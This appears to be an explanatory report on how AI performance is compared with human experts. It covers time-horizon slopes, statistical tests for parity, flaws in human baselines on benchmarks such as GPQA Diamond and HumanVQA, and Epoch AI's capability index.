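How suddenly AI's success rate changes depends on the pace of progress as well as the steepness of the curve. Suppose AI succeeds at a certain kind of task 10% of the time, or odds of one to nine. To reach 90%, or nine to one, its odds have to improve 81-fold. With METR's slope, that takes about 13½ doublings of the time horizon. At one doubling every seven months, the change takes about eight years, and at one every four months, it takes four and a half.

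With the MIT slope, the same change takes about 54 doublings, but the time horizon in the MIT data doubles every 2.7 months, so the change takes about twelve years. The doubling time is short partly because the curve is flat, so a small rise in success moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The METR figures still imply a faster change, but the difference is smaller than the fourfold gap in slopes suggests.

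These are averages over many tasks, and an average can rise slowly while individual tasks change abruptly. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of about that length overall. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if each attempt had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the model and the length of the task.

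In the MIT study, each model wrote only one answer to each example, so a 60% success rate could mean that AI is fairly unreliable at everything, or that it is very reliable at 60% of the tasks and almost always fails the others. In the second case, the average could climb smoothly by 8 to 10 points a year even if ability at each task jumped from failure to success, because the jumps would come at different times.

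Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments, firms and workers have several years to prepare. Their evidence supports this for large groups of text-based tasks, and therefore for a government planning retraining programmes. It is less reassuring for someone who spends most of the week on one kind of document, because a single new model might be able to do most of their job.

The two curves also differ in how much taking on longer projects would help a worker stay ahead of AI. Suppose AI now succeeds at 60% of a worker's one-hour tasks. With METR's slope, it would succeed at 34% of ten-hour tasks and take between 13 and 23 months to reach 60%. With the MIT slope, it would succeed at 53% of ten-hour tasks and take about nine months to reach 60%.

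## What exactly must be true for AI to outperform the median expert?

A success rate of 60% shows how often AI does a task well enough, but not whether the median expert would do it better. That requires a human baseline. Researchers can compare AI with the baseline in several ways, and the same results can put AI ahead by one method and behind by another.

### Four tests that can disagree

| Test | AI outperforms the experts if |
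|---|---|
| Median | its score is higher than the median expert's |
| Random expert | it beats an expert picked at random more than half the time, with a tie counting as half a win |
| Mean | its score is higher than the experts' average |
| Task by task | it does better than the expert on more than half of the individual tasks |

If *A* is the AI's score and *H* is the score of an expert picked at random, the random-expert test requires

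P(A > H) + ½ P(A = H) > ½

Suppose nine experts score 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 62, 64, 90 and 95, and an AI scores 61. The median is 60, so the AI passes the median test. It also beats five of the nine experts, or 56%, and passes the random-expert test. But the experts' mean is 62.3, because the two best scores pull it up, so the AI fails the mean test. A client who would otherwise hire one of the nine at random will usually get better work from the AI. But a firm that employs all nine and cares about their total output would lose by replacing them with nine copies of the AI, which would score 549 points in total against the experts' 561.

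The median and random-expert tests agree here because the AI has a single score. If its score varies between runs, they can disagree. Suppose it scores 61 on six runs out of ten and 30 on the other four, perhaps because it fails to open a file. Its median score is still 61, but it beats a random expert only a third of the time (0.6 × 5/9). Researchers sometimes confuse the two tests. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to compare two groups, shows whether scores in one group tend to be higher than scores in the other. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that it is not strictly a test of medians unless the two sets of scores have a similar shape.

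Averages can also hide what happens on individual tasks. Suppose an AI scores 100 on four tasks and 50 on six, while an expert scores 60 on all ten. The AI has the higher average, 70 to 60, but scores lower on six of the ten tasks. The average is the better guide if an excellent result on one task makes up for a poor one on another, as it might for someone who needs a single good advertising slogan. It is a worse guide for tax returns, because a client with a bad return gains nothing from another client's perfect one.

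Real evaluations disagree in the same way. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole et al., 2025) applied five tests to a 2019 program that detects seizures in newborns from recordings of brain activity. Nobody knows for certain when a seizure is happening, so the tests compared the program with three experts who had marked the same recordings. Four of the tests replaced each expert in turn with the program and measured how much the group's agreement fell. It fell too far in all four, including one that required the program to be an adequate substitute for only one of the three experts. The program passed the remaining test, which compared its agreement with the experts' majority view to the experts' agreement with one another.

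Kljajic and colleagues simulated groups of 30 raters, some accurate and some not, to see which tests were reliable. A test that required a rater to match only one other passed almost everyone, and a test that required a match with all of them rejected many accurate raters. The best test used the average change in agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a standard closer to the median threshold. Under it, an AI can replace human annotators if it has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of them, after an allowance for cost.

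### Why wins plus ties flatters AI

When judges compare two pieces of work, they often can't choose between them. Some studies, including OpenAI's GDPval, therefore report *wins plus ties*, the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's. It is tempting to treat 50% as the *parity line*, the score at which the two are equally good. But if two equal parties tie at a rate of *t*, each wins half of the remaining comparisons, so each one's wins plus ties come to

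(1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

If a measure counts wins plus ties, and 20% of comparisons are ties, parity is at 60%. An AI that wins 35%, ties 20% and loses 45% scores 55%, although it loses more often than it wins. The expert would score 65%. If a tie instead counts as half a win for each side, the AI scores 45%, the expert scores 55%, and parity is at 50%. Wins plus ties is still useful to a client who wants to know how often the AI's work would be no worse than the expert's.

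### How much of the result could be luck?

If an AI wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 220 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 6.6 percentage points either way, so the AI has to win about 57% of the comparisons to show that it is really ahead. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

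The experts are also a sample, and a median based on nine people is very uncertain. Each randomly chosen expert has an even chance of scoring below the profession's true median. That median falls outside the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score only if at least eight of the nine experts are on the same side of it, which happens 3.9% of the time. For the nine experts above, this 96% interval runs from 45 to 90. An AI exactly at the profession's median would beat at least five of nine experts half the time, so a score of 61 is hardly evidence that the AI has passed the median. To rule out luck at the usual 5% level, the AI would have to beat at least eight of nine experts, or 59 of a hundred.

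These calculations assume that the results are independent, but comparisons on the same task are usually correlated, because a task that suits AI will suit it whoever grades it. Comparisons by the same grader are also correlated, because they reflect that person's tastes. If the comparisons come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between two results in the same group, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 220 comparisons consist of 44 tasks with five graders each, and the correlation within a task is 0.5, the margin rises from 6.6 points to 11.4. If 11 graders made 20 comparisons each, a correlation of only 0.1 within each grader's results would have nearly the same effect.

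Researchers often ignore this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when a model answers the same questions repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true margins of error 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for groups of related questions. It also recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually removes some of the noise because both face the same easy and hard questions. The same method works for comparing an AI with an expert on the same tasks.

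Repeated testing adds another risk, since developers keep releasing new models. Suppose twenty models exactly match the median expert, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing to be ahead by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to be ahead is about 40%.

### When a small gap counts as parity

If an AI wins 48% of 220 comparisons, the difference from 50% is not statistically significant. The AI's true win rate could easily be 43%, though some researchers would call the result parity. As Krishnamachari points out, a non-significant difference may mean that two methods are equally good or that the study was too small to tell them apart.

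A *non-inferiority* test deals with this by setting a margin in advance, the largest shortfall that wouldn't matter in practice. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval is above that limit. The table uses a margin of five points, so the whole interval must be above 45%.

| AI's win rate | Comparisons | 95% interval | Non-inferior? | Better than the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 220 | 41.4% to 54.6% | Not shown | Not shown |
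| 48% | 4,000 | 46.5% to 49.5% | Yes | No, slightly worse |
| 54% | 220 | 47.4% to 60.6% | Yes | Not shown |
| 54% | 4,000 | 52.5% to 55.5% | Yes | Yes |

An AI that wins 48% of 4,000 comparisons with experts is significantly worse than they are, but it is also non-inferior because the gap is smaller than the margin allowed for non-inferiority. An AI that wins 54% of 4,000 comparisons has clearly outperformed them.

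The method's weak point is the choice of margin. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) notes that margins are often hard to justify, even though the test's guarantee applies only to the margin chosen. An accounting firm could base its margin on the point at which correcting the AI's extra errors costs more than the firm saves in wages. The firm would learn very little if it instead picked a round number after seeing the results.

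### Time, attempts, cost and tools

AI can outperform human experts under one time limit and trail them under another, even on the same tasks. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is a set of machine learning research tasks that both people and AI attempted. Stanford HAI's *technical performance*, a chapter of the university's AI Index, reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but the experts overtook them with more time. Those AI systems are now long out of date.

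Which of two current models scores higher can also depend on the time limit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points when the limits were cut to an eighth or less. The two were level at a quarter of the limit, and Fable led by ten points at the full limit. The limit can matter even when the AI doesn't reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when the researchers told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four. *OWE-Bench* has no human baseline, but if it had one, the date when AI passed it could depend on how long the researchers told the model it had.

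The number of attempts matters about as much. Fable averaged 54.6% on *OWE-Bench*, but its best of eight attempts at each task averaged 68.3%. If the median engineer scored 60%, the AI would be behind on the first measure and ahead on the second. The higher figure is hard to achieve in practice, because the researchers used the final grades to pick the best attempt. When they used scores on the test cases available to the AI instead, the improvement over a random attempt was about half as large. A fair comparison would give experts the same number of attempts, or require the AI to choose which one to submit.

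Making eight attempts also multiplies the cost. One attempt by Fable cost about $105 on average, so the best of eight cost about $840 per task, which might or might not be less than an engineer's fee. A spending limit can also change which AI to test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored best at between about 33 cents and $50 an attempt, but came fourth when cost didn't matter.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. They would also test an AI together with its built-in tools, since that is how people use it. These aims can conflict. If the AI has a built-in calculator and the accountants have to work on paper, the test is realistic only for the AI. Letting both use their normal tools better shows who would do the job better, but it doesn't measure what either can do unaided.

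An expert's normal tools now often include AI. If the experts in the comparison work without it, a crossover shows that AI could do better than a person who doesn't use AI. The much stronger finding, that the median expert no longer adds anything to what the AI can do alone, requires a crossover with experts who use it.

### Where would AI have placed among 29 teams?

Instead of comparing AI with a single human score, researchers can place it in a full ranking. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, did this with a data science competition from October 2025. Eighty people in 29 teams worked on 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital and which insurance claims were fraudulent. If *n* teams entered a challenge, the team in place *r* scored

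(n + 1 − r)/n

The winner scored 1, and the last team scored 1/n. Teams that didn't enter scored zero. Luo and colleagues averaged the scores within each industry and then across all six.

Three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the challenges after the competition. MorphMind would have placed 9th with a score of 0.510, Claude Code 10th with 0.458 and Julius AI 11th with 0.382. The median team scored 0.156. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had one chance to write a program for each challenge, beat the median with 0.183.

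But the median was low largely because teams scored zero on challenges they skipped. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the other five industries would have scored 0.167, which is lower than GPT-4o's score. The overall median therefore reflects how many challenges teams entered as well as how good they were. Averaged across individual challenges, MorphMind beat about half of the teams that had entered each one, while GPT-4o beat fewer than a fifth. By this measure, MorphMind, the best agent, was roughly level with the median entrant.

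The teams and agents also worked under different conditions, which makes it hard to call this a crossover. Teams of up to four people had ten days, up to 100 submissions per challenge and any AI tools they liked. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, and might have done better with more time. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential, since the best team scored 0.860 and the strongest entries combined human judgement with AI. That is good evidence that a strong team with AI could beat these agents working alone for ten minutes per challenge. The competition had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how the median unaided data scientist would have done.

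### Right once or right every time

An AI can score higher than a person on average and still be less dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version in a group four times.

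| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try accuracy raised to the power of 16. The models did much better than that because many of their errors fell on the same few questions, which they got wrong every time. METR's tests showed a similar pattern of repeated success or repeated failure. Even so, Astra's lead over Opus grew from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

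Four people also answered one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, so they seem to have passed the typical person. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people got right, which raised the human score from 80.3%. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, which probably lowered the AI scores.

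The same five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. This isn't directly comparable to the human score of 90.8%, which is for single tries. Nobody tested how consistent the people were. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 tries right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people also tend to repeat their mistakes.

The result also depends on the mix of questions. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and language, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. A test with more image questions would therefore have favoured people.

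### A protocol for declaring a crossover

1. Define the task, the group of experts and the test AI has to pass, such as scoring higher than the median accountant with five years' experience. Decide how to count ties, and set a margin if the claim is only that AI is no worse.
2. Fix the time limit, tools, maximum cost and number of attempts for both sides. Decide who chooses the final attempt and whether the experts may use AI.
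3. Work out how many experts, tasks and graders the test needs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends justifying the sample size and explaining which analyses were planned in advance, as well as how the researchers handled multiple comparisons and decisions to stop early.
4. Use new tasks, and don't tell the graders which work came from AI. Keep the final test cases hidden, since models on *OWE-Bench* scored 18 points higher on the cases provided to them than on hidden ones.
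5. Run the AI several times on each task. Report its average score and how often it succeeds every time, and test the experts' consistency too if the claim is about reliability.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the gap between AI and the median expert, allowing for the uncertainty in both scores and for related results from the same task or grader. Declare a crossover only if the whole interval is above zero.
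7. Publish the full range of human scores along with the median. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks for the number of people, how the researchers recruited them and any important differences between the human and AI tests.
8. Repeat the test on fresh tasks before announcing the result, especially if many earlier models have taken it. Give the date of the crossover as a range, from the last model that clearly fell short to the first that clearly passed.

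## How much does the answer depend on which people are tested, and how?

Finding a crossover means comparing the AI's score with a human score, and both are measurements. The human score depends on whom the researchers recruit, what those people can see, how long they have and how hard they try. Changing any of these can turn a win for AI into a loss, even if the AI stays the same.

### Twenty models against four human scores

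Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *HumanVQA* for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They first checked the papers behind 101 such benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 28 didn't report the number of participants, only one reported a time limit and only one reported the screen resolution. As Kang and colleagues point out, the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

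They then had people answer 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each cut down to two options so that guesses would be right half the time. The image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for participants to look around it, or until they chose to move on. The question came either before the image or only after it. The 153 participants gave 35,136 answers. The table shows the results for the 100 people who took the main test online. Another 20 took it in person, and 33 took a version with the original answer options.

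| Time with the image | When the question appeared | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points for people who could take their time, but only 1.8 points for those who had just a glimpse and couldn't search for anything. The gap between the hardest and easiest conditions ranged from 6.7 to 24.4 points across benchmarks.

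Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen beat the people in the first row of the table, but only six beat the people in the last row. Whether the other seven of those thirteen did better than people depended on how the people saw the image.

Few researchers would call an 80-millisecond glimpse a fair test of human ability. Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it is closest to how models receive their questions. But both conditions with unlimited viewing seem reasonable, and their results differ by five points.

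Even the best condition probably understates what people can do. Participants who could look for as long as they liked typically moved on after two or three seconds, and they couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, they got 60.6% right, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on their participants' screens. An AI that scored 80% on V\* would beat these participants by about 19 points but fall about 19 points short of the published human score.

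### Two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

The same problem affects tests of experts. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. AI developers have often used GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, to compare their models with people who have PhDs. Two widely quoted expert scores on GPQA Diamond are 81.2% and 69.7%.

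The higher score comes from the people who checked the questions when Rein and colleagues created GPQA in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as keeping only questions that two experts in the field both got right and most skilled people from other fields got wrong. Under that rule alone, the experts would have scored 100%. But Rein and colleagues also included questions that one expert missed, if that expert understood the mistake afterwards, which lowered the score to 81.2%.

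The test-takers' answers helped decide which questions were kept, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, so their score is too high. Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of getting any question right, and the researchers keep only the questions that two experts both got right. Those two score 100% on the remaining questions, but an equally good third expert would still score 65%.

The lower score comes from a new group of experts with PhDs. OpenAI recruited them to answer the Diamond questions so it could compare their scores with its o1 model's. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), doesn't give the number of experts, their pay or their time limit.

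Later sources have confused the two. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* gives the score as 69.7% but credits it to the original paper, and OpenAI's own *FrontierScience* does the same with a rounded 70%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives a third figure for Diamond, 65%, which is what the original experts scored on the wider set of questions.

The choice of baseline changed which model was first to outperform the experts. On a single try, o1 scored 77.3%, above OpenAI's baseline, so OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 had outperformed the experts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses the 81.2% baseline and names OpenAI's o3 as the first, with a score of 87.7% in December 2024. OpenAI's baseline better predicts how a new expert would do, because its experts had no part in choosing the questions. But we can't say how precise it is without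 knowing how many experts were tested. Both baselines are also averages, so neither shows the median expert's score.

### Credentials, specialities and effort

A PhD shows that someone has trained in a field, but people with the same degree can get very different scores. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 chemical reasoning questions and averaged 73.3%. One scored 94.1% on questions from his own speciality. On 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the right answer. That figure would have been about 86% if each chemist had independently had a 73.3% chance of getting each question right. The group did better because its members had different gaps in their knowledge.

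OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 140 of the questions wrong, for a score of about 77%. That was slightly better than the average chemist but much worse than the specialist or the group. A company with a question about one kind of reaction would normally ask someone who works on that reaction, so the average of eight chemists from different specialities is too easy a standard for that company.

Even a single publisher can change its human baseline from one year to the next. MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables. Stanford HAI's 2025 report compared models with a "medium" human expert, who scored 82.6%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead used the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. Nine of the models in the 2026 chart scored above the medium expert, but the leading model, at 88.2%, was still below the best one.

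Recruitment also affects the result. Kang and colleagues found their online participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $14 an hour. That is a reasonable way to find ordinary adults to look at pictures, but experts are harder to recruit. Tax accountants who are free to take a test during tax season, for example, may not be typical of the profession, and a researcher who asks colleagues to take part may get people who all trained in the same place.

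People who don't try can lower a baseline a lot. Suppose a fifth of the participants click at random on a four-option test and score 25%, while the rest score 80%. The average falls to 69%, so an AI that scores 75% appears to beat people, although it scored lower than everyone who made an effort. The median would still be 80%. Kang and colleagues excluded one participant whose typical response time was a tenth of a second. They also used attention checks and rejected anyone who took more than 140 minutes, which removed more than a fifth of those who started the main online test. A time limit like this can bias the baseline too, if some of the slow participants were the most careful.

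Researchers can measure effort by recording how long people spend on each question, and encourage it by paying bonuses for good results. Practice questions help experts who may otherwise lose marks because they know the subject but not the test, such as a chemist who hasn't taken a multiple-choice exam for twenty years or an accountant who has never used the examiner's software.

### The translation parity claim of 2018

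Studies of translation often use human judges as well as human competitors, so the choice of judges matters too. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. Bilingual judges rated translated sentences one at a time, and their ratings for the system and for people did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

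Two other groups re-examined the result within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), asked professional translators to compare the machine's translations with human ones. When the translators saw single sentences, they judged the machine's version more accurate 50% of the time and the human version 41% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they judged the machine's version more accurate 37% of the time and the human version 52%. Some mistakes only show up in a longer text, such as when a translation gives the same company different names in two paragraphs.

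*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than other judges did. It also found that about half of the Chinese test material had originally been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which made this material easier for the machine to translate. The human translations were better than the machine's on articles first written in Chinese.

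These results are eight years old and describe a kind of system that general-purpose language models have since overtaken. In recent rounds of WMT, the field's annual contest, judges have rated the best systems level with or above the human translation for some language pairs and below it for others. The contest now uses longer passages, and in 2025 its organisers chose difficult texts because easier ones no longer separated the leading systems. Whether AI has passed the median translator therefore depends on the languages and the type of text, and AI remains weaker in languages with little written material to learn from.

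### What companies disclose about their baselines

When an AI company tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, it often treats expert performance as a warning threshold. A poor human baseline can mislead the people deciding on safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard, therefore sets out what a report should include about the people tested. The report should give the number of participants, how the company recruited them, their qualifications, their time limit, the tools they could use and the uncertainty in their scores. For full credit, it should also explain how the company motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.

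In the standard's hypothetical example of good practice, fifteen experts with PhDs earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for a high score. They have eight hours, can use the internet but not AI, and average seven and a half minutes per question. According to the standard, if experts don't have enough time, tools or motivation, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. In an advertisement, the same mistake would exaggerate the product's abilities.

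A company can leave out a human baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison. The obvious substitute is an earlier model, but if each new model is only slightly better than the last, every report can show a small change while the models gradually become dangerous.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which they had helped to write. All three reports came out before the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at least the minimum on no more than 5 of 19 relevant criteria for a single test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did so on 11 of 23 for its best test, and OpenAI's report on o3 did so on 11 of 20 for one of its tests.

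The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published studies, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The original report showed that the model had improved, but not that it was doing as well as experts.

But adding those scores created a new problem. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the experts had to pick out every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one, which is much easier. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% in the easier format and 44% in the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly. The comparison may therefore have greatly overstated Gemini's performance relative to the experts.

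Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had to use their own judgement to apply the criteria. They also had the impression that company reports were becoming more detailed.

### When a better baseline wouldn't change the answer

Good baselines are expensive, and sometimes they make no difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts leaving one out if the tasks are trivially easy for people or if weaker models are already far ahead of experts. GPQA Diamond now meets the second condition. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best model scored 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that models score so close to the top that the test can hardly distinguish between them. A model that scores 95% is above the expert average whether that average is 65%, 69.7% or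 81.2%, and GPT-4, which scored 39% in 2023, was below all three. The choice of average mattered only for models that scored in between, such as o1.

The results from *HumanVQA* follow the same pattern. Six of the twenty models beat people in all four viewing conditions and seven lost in all four, so the choice of condition did not affect whether these thirteen models beat people. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, 12.5 points above the highest human score.

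This is a good argument against spending a lot of money on a human baseline for an old test. It is much weaker for a test that AI has only just begun to pass, because the AI and human scores are close and a few points can change which is ahead. Baseline errors therefore matter most for estimates of when a crossover happened. Researchers also need some idea of how wrong the baseline might be before they treat a large lead as conclusive. The two human scores on V\* are 38 points apart, so even a 30-point lead, which would normally seem safe, could depend on which score is used.

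A large lead over the average expert also doesn't show how AI compares with the best experts. Errors in the answer key make that comparison harder, because an expert who answers every question correctly loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of the answers in GPQA Diamond's key are correct, and argues that the true figure is probably well above 74%. If 5% of the key were wrong, a perfect expert would score 95%, about the same as the leading models.

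## Can people and AI systems be placed on one continuous scale?

A human baseline applies only to the test it was measured on, and tests such as GPQA Diamond stop being informative once AI systems score near the maximum. To follow progress over longer periods, researchers have combined many benchmarks into a single scale of AI capability, and one group has tried to place people on it. If that worked, a single graph would show when AI passed the median expert.

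### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It gives each AI model a single number, estimated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. The index uses *item response theory*, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. This method estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty from the same table of scores.

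Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this equation for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, measured by its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*, sets how quickly the score rises with capability. The *link function*, σ, is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve as the Elo system, with the benchmark in place of the opponent, but gives each benchmark its own slope instead of using one slope for every game as Elo does.

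WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4. Comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope about 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope about 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 more to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to its difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

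The equation can also be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the easy test, so it is 10 points above A. B scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 20 points above A.

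Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and not release dates or the computing power behind each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. The equation depends only on gaps, so Epoch has to choose the scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with an ECI of 100.

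Epoch recently changed how it calculates uncertainty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the new method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and lets Epoch compare two models directly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

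Perfect scores are a problem for the method because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch counts them as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on this choice. With ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% puts it 44 points above.

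### Has progress accelerated?

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the highest score rose by 6 points a year.

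Epoch fitted the 14-point trend to record-setting models up to June 2026. For the week Fable 5.2 came out, the trend predicted that a new record-holder would score about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval. This may be an early sign of faster progress, but one model at the edge of the expected range is weak evidence.

The case for the earlier acceleration is stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

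A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve only to earlier models and compared its predictions with the performance of models released over the next six months. They then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that a burst of small updates wouldn't look like rapid progress.

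On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this acceleration came on top of exponential growth, because the straight lines were on a logarithmic scale. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the change to April 2024, with the ECI rising by about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

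WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests that the test conditions may be the reason, since models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't been training them to work that way. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes it easier for companies to train models. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

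### The argument that AI capability has no good y-axis

A graph can show acceleration only if each step up its vertical axis represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says the ECI has this property in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A sceptical argument from 2026 is that no measure of AI capability has this property, so a graph of AI progress has no good y-axis.

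The gap between 20°C and 30°C is the same as the gap between 70°C and 80°C. Exam marks usually don't have this property. A student who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. The marks rank the students but give little information about the size of the gap in ability between them.

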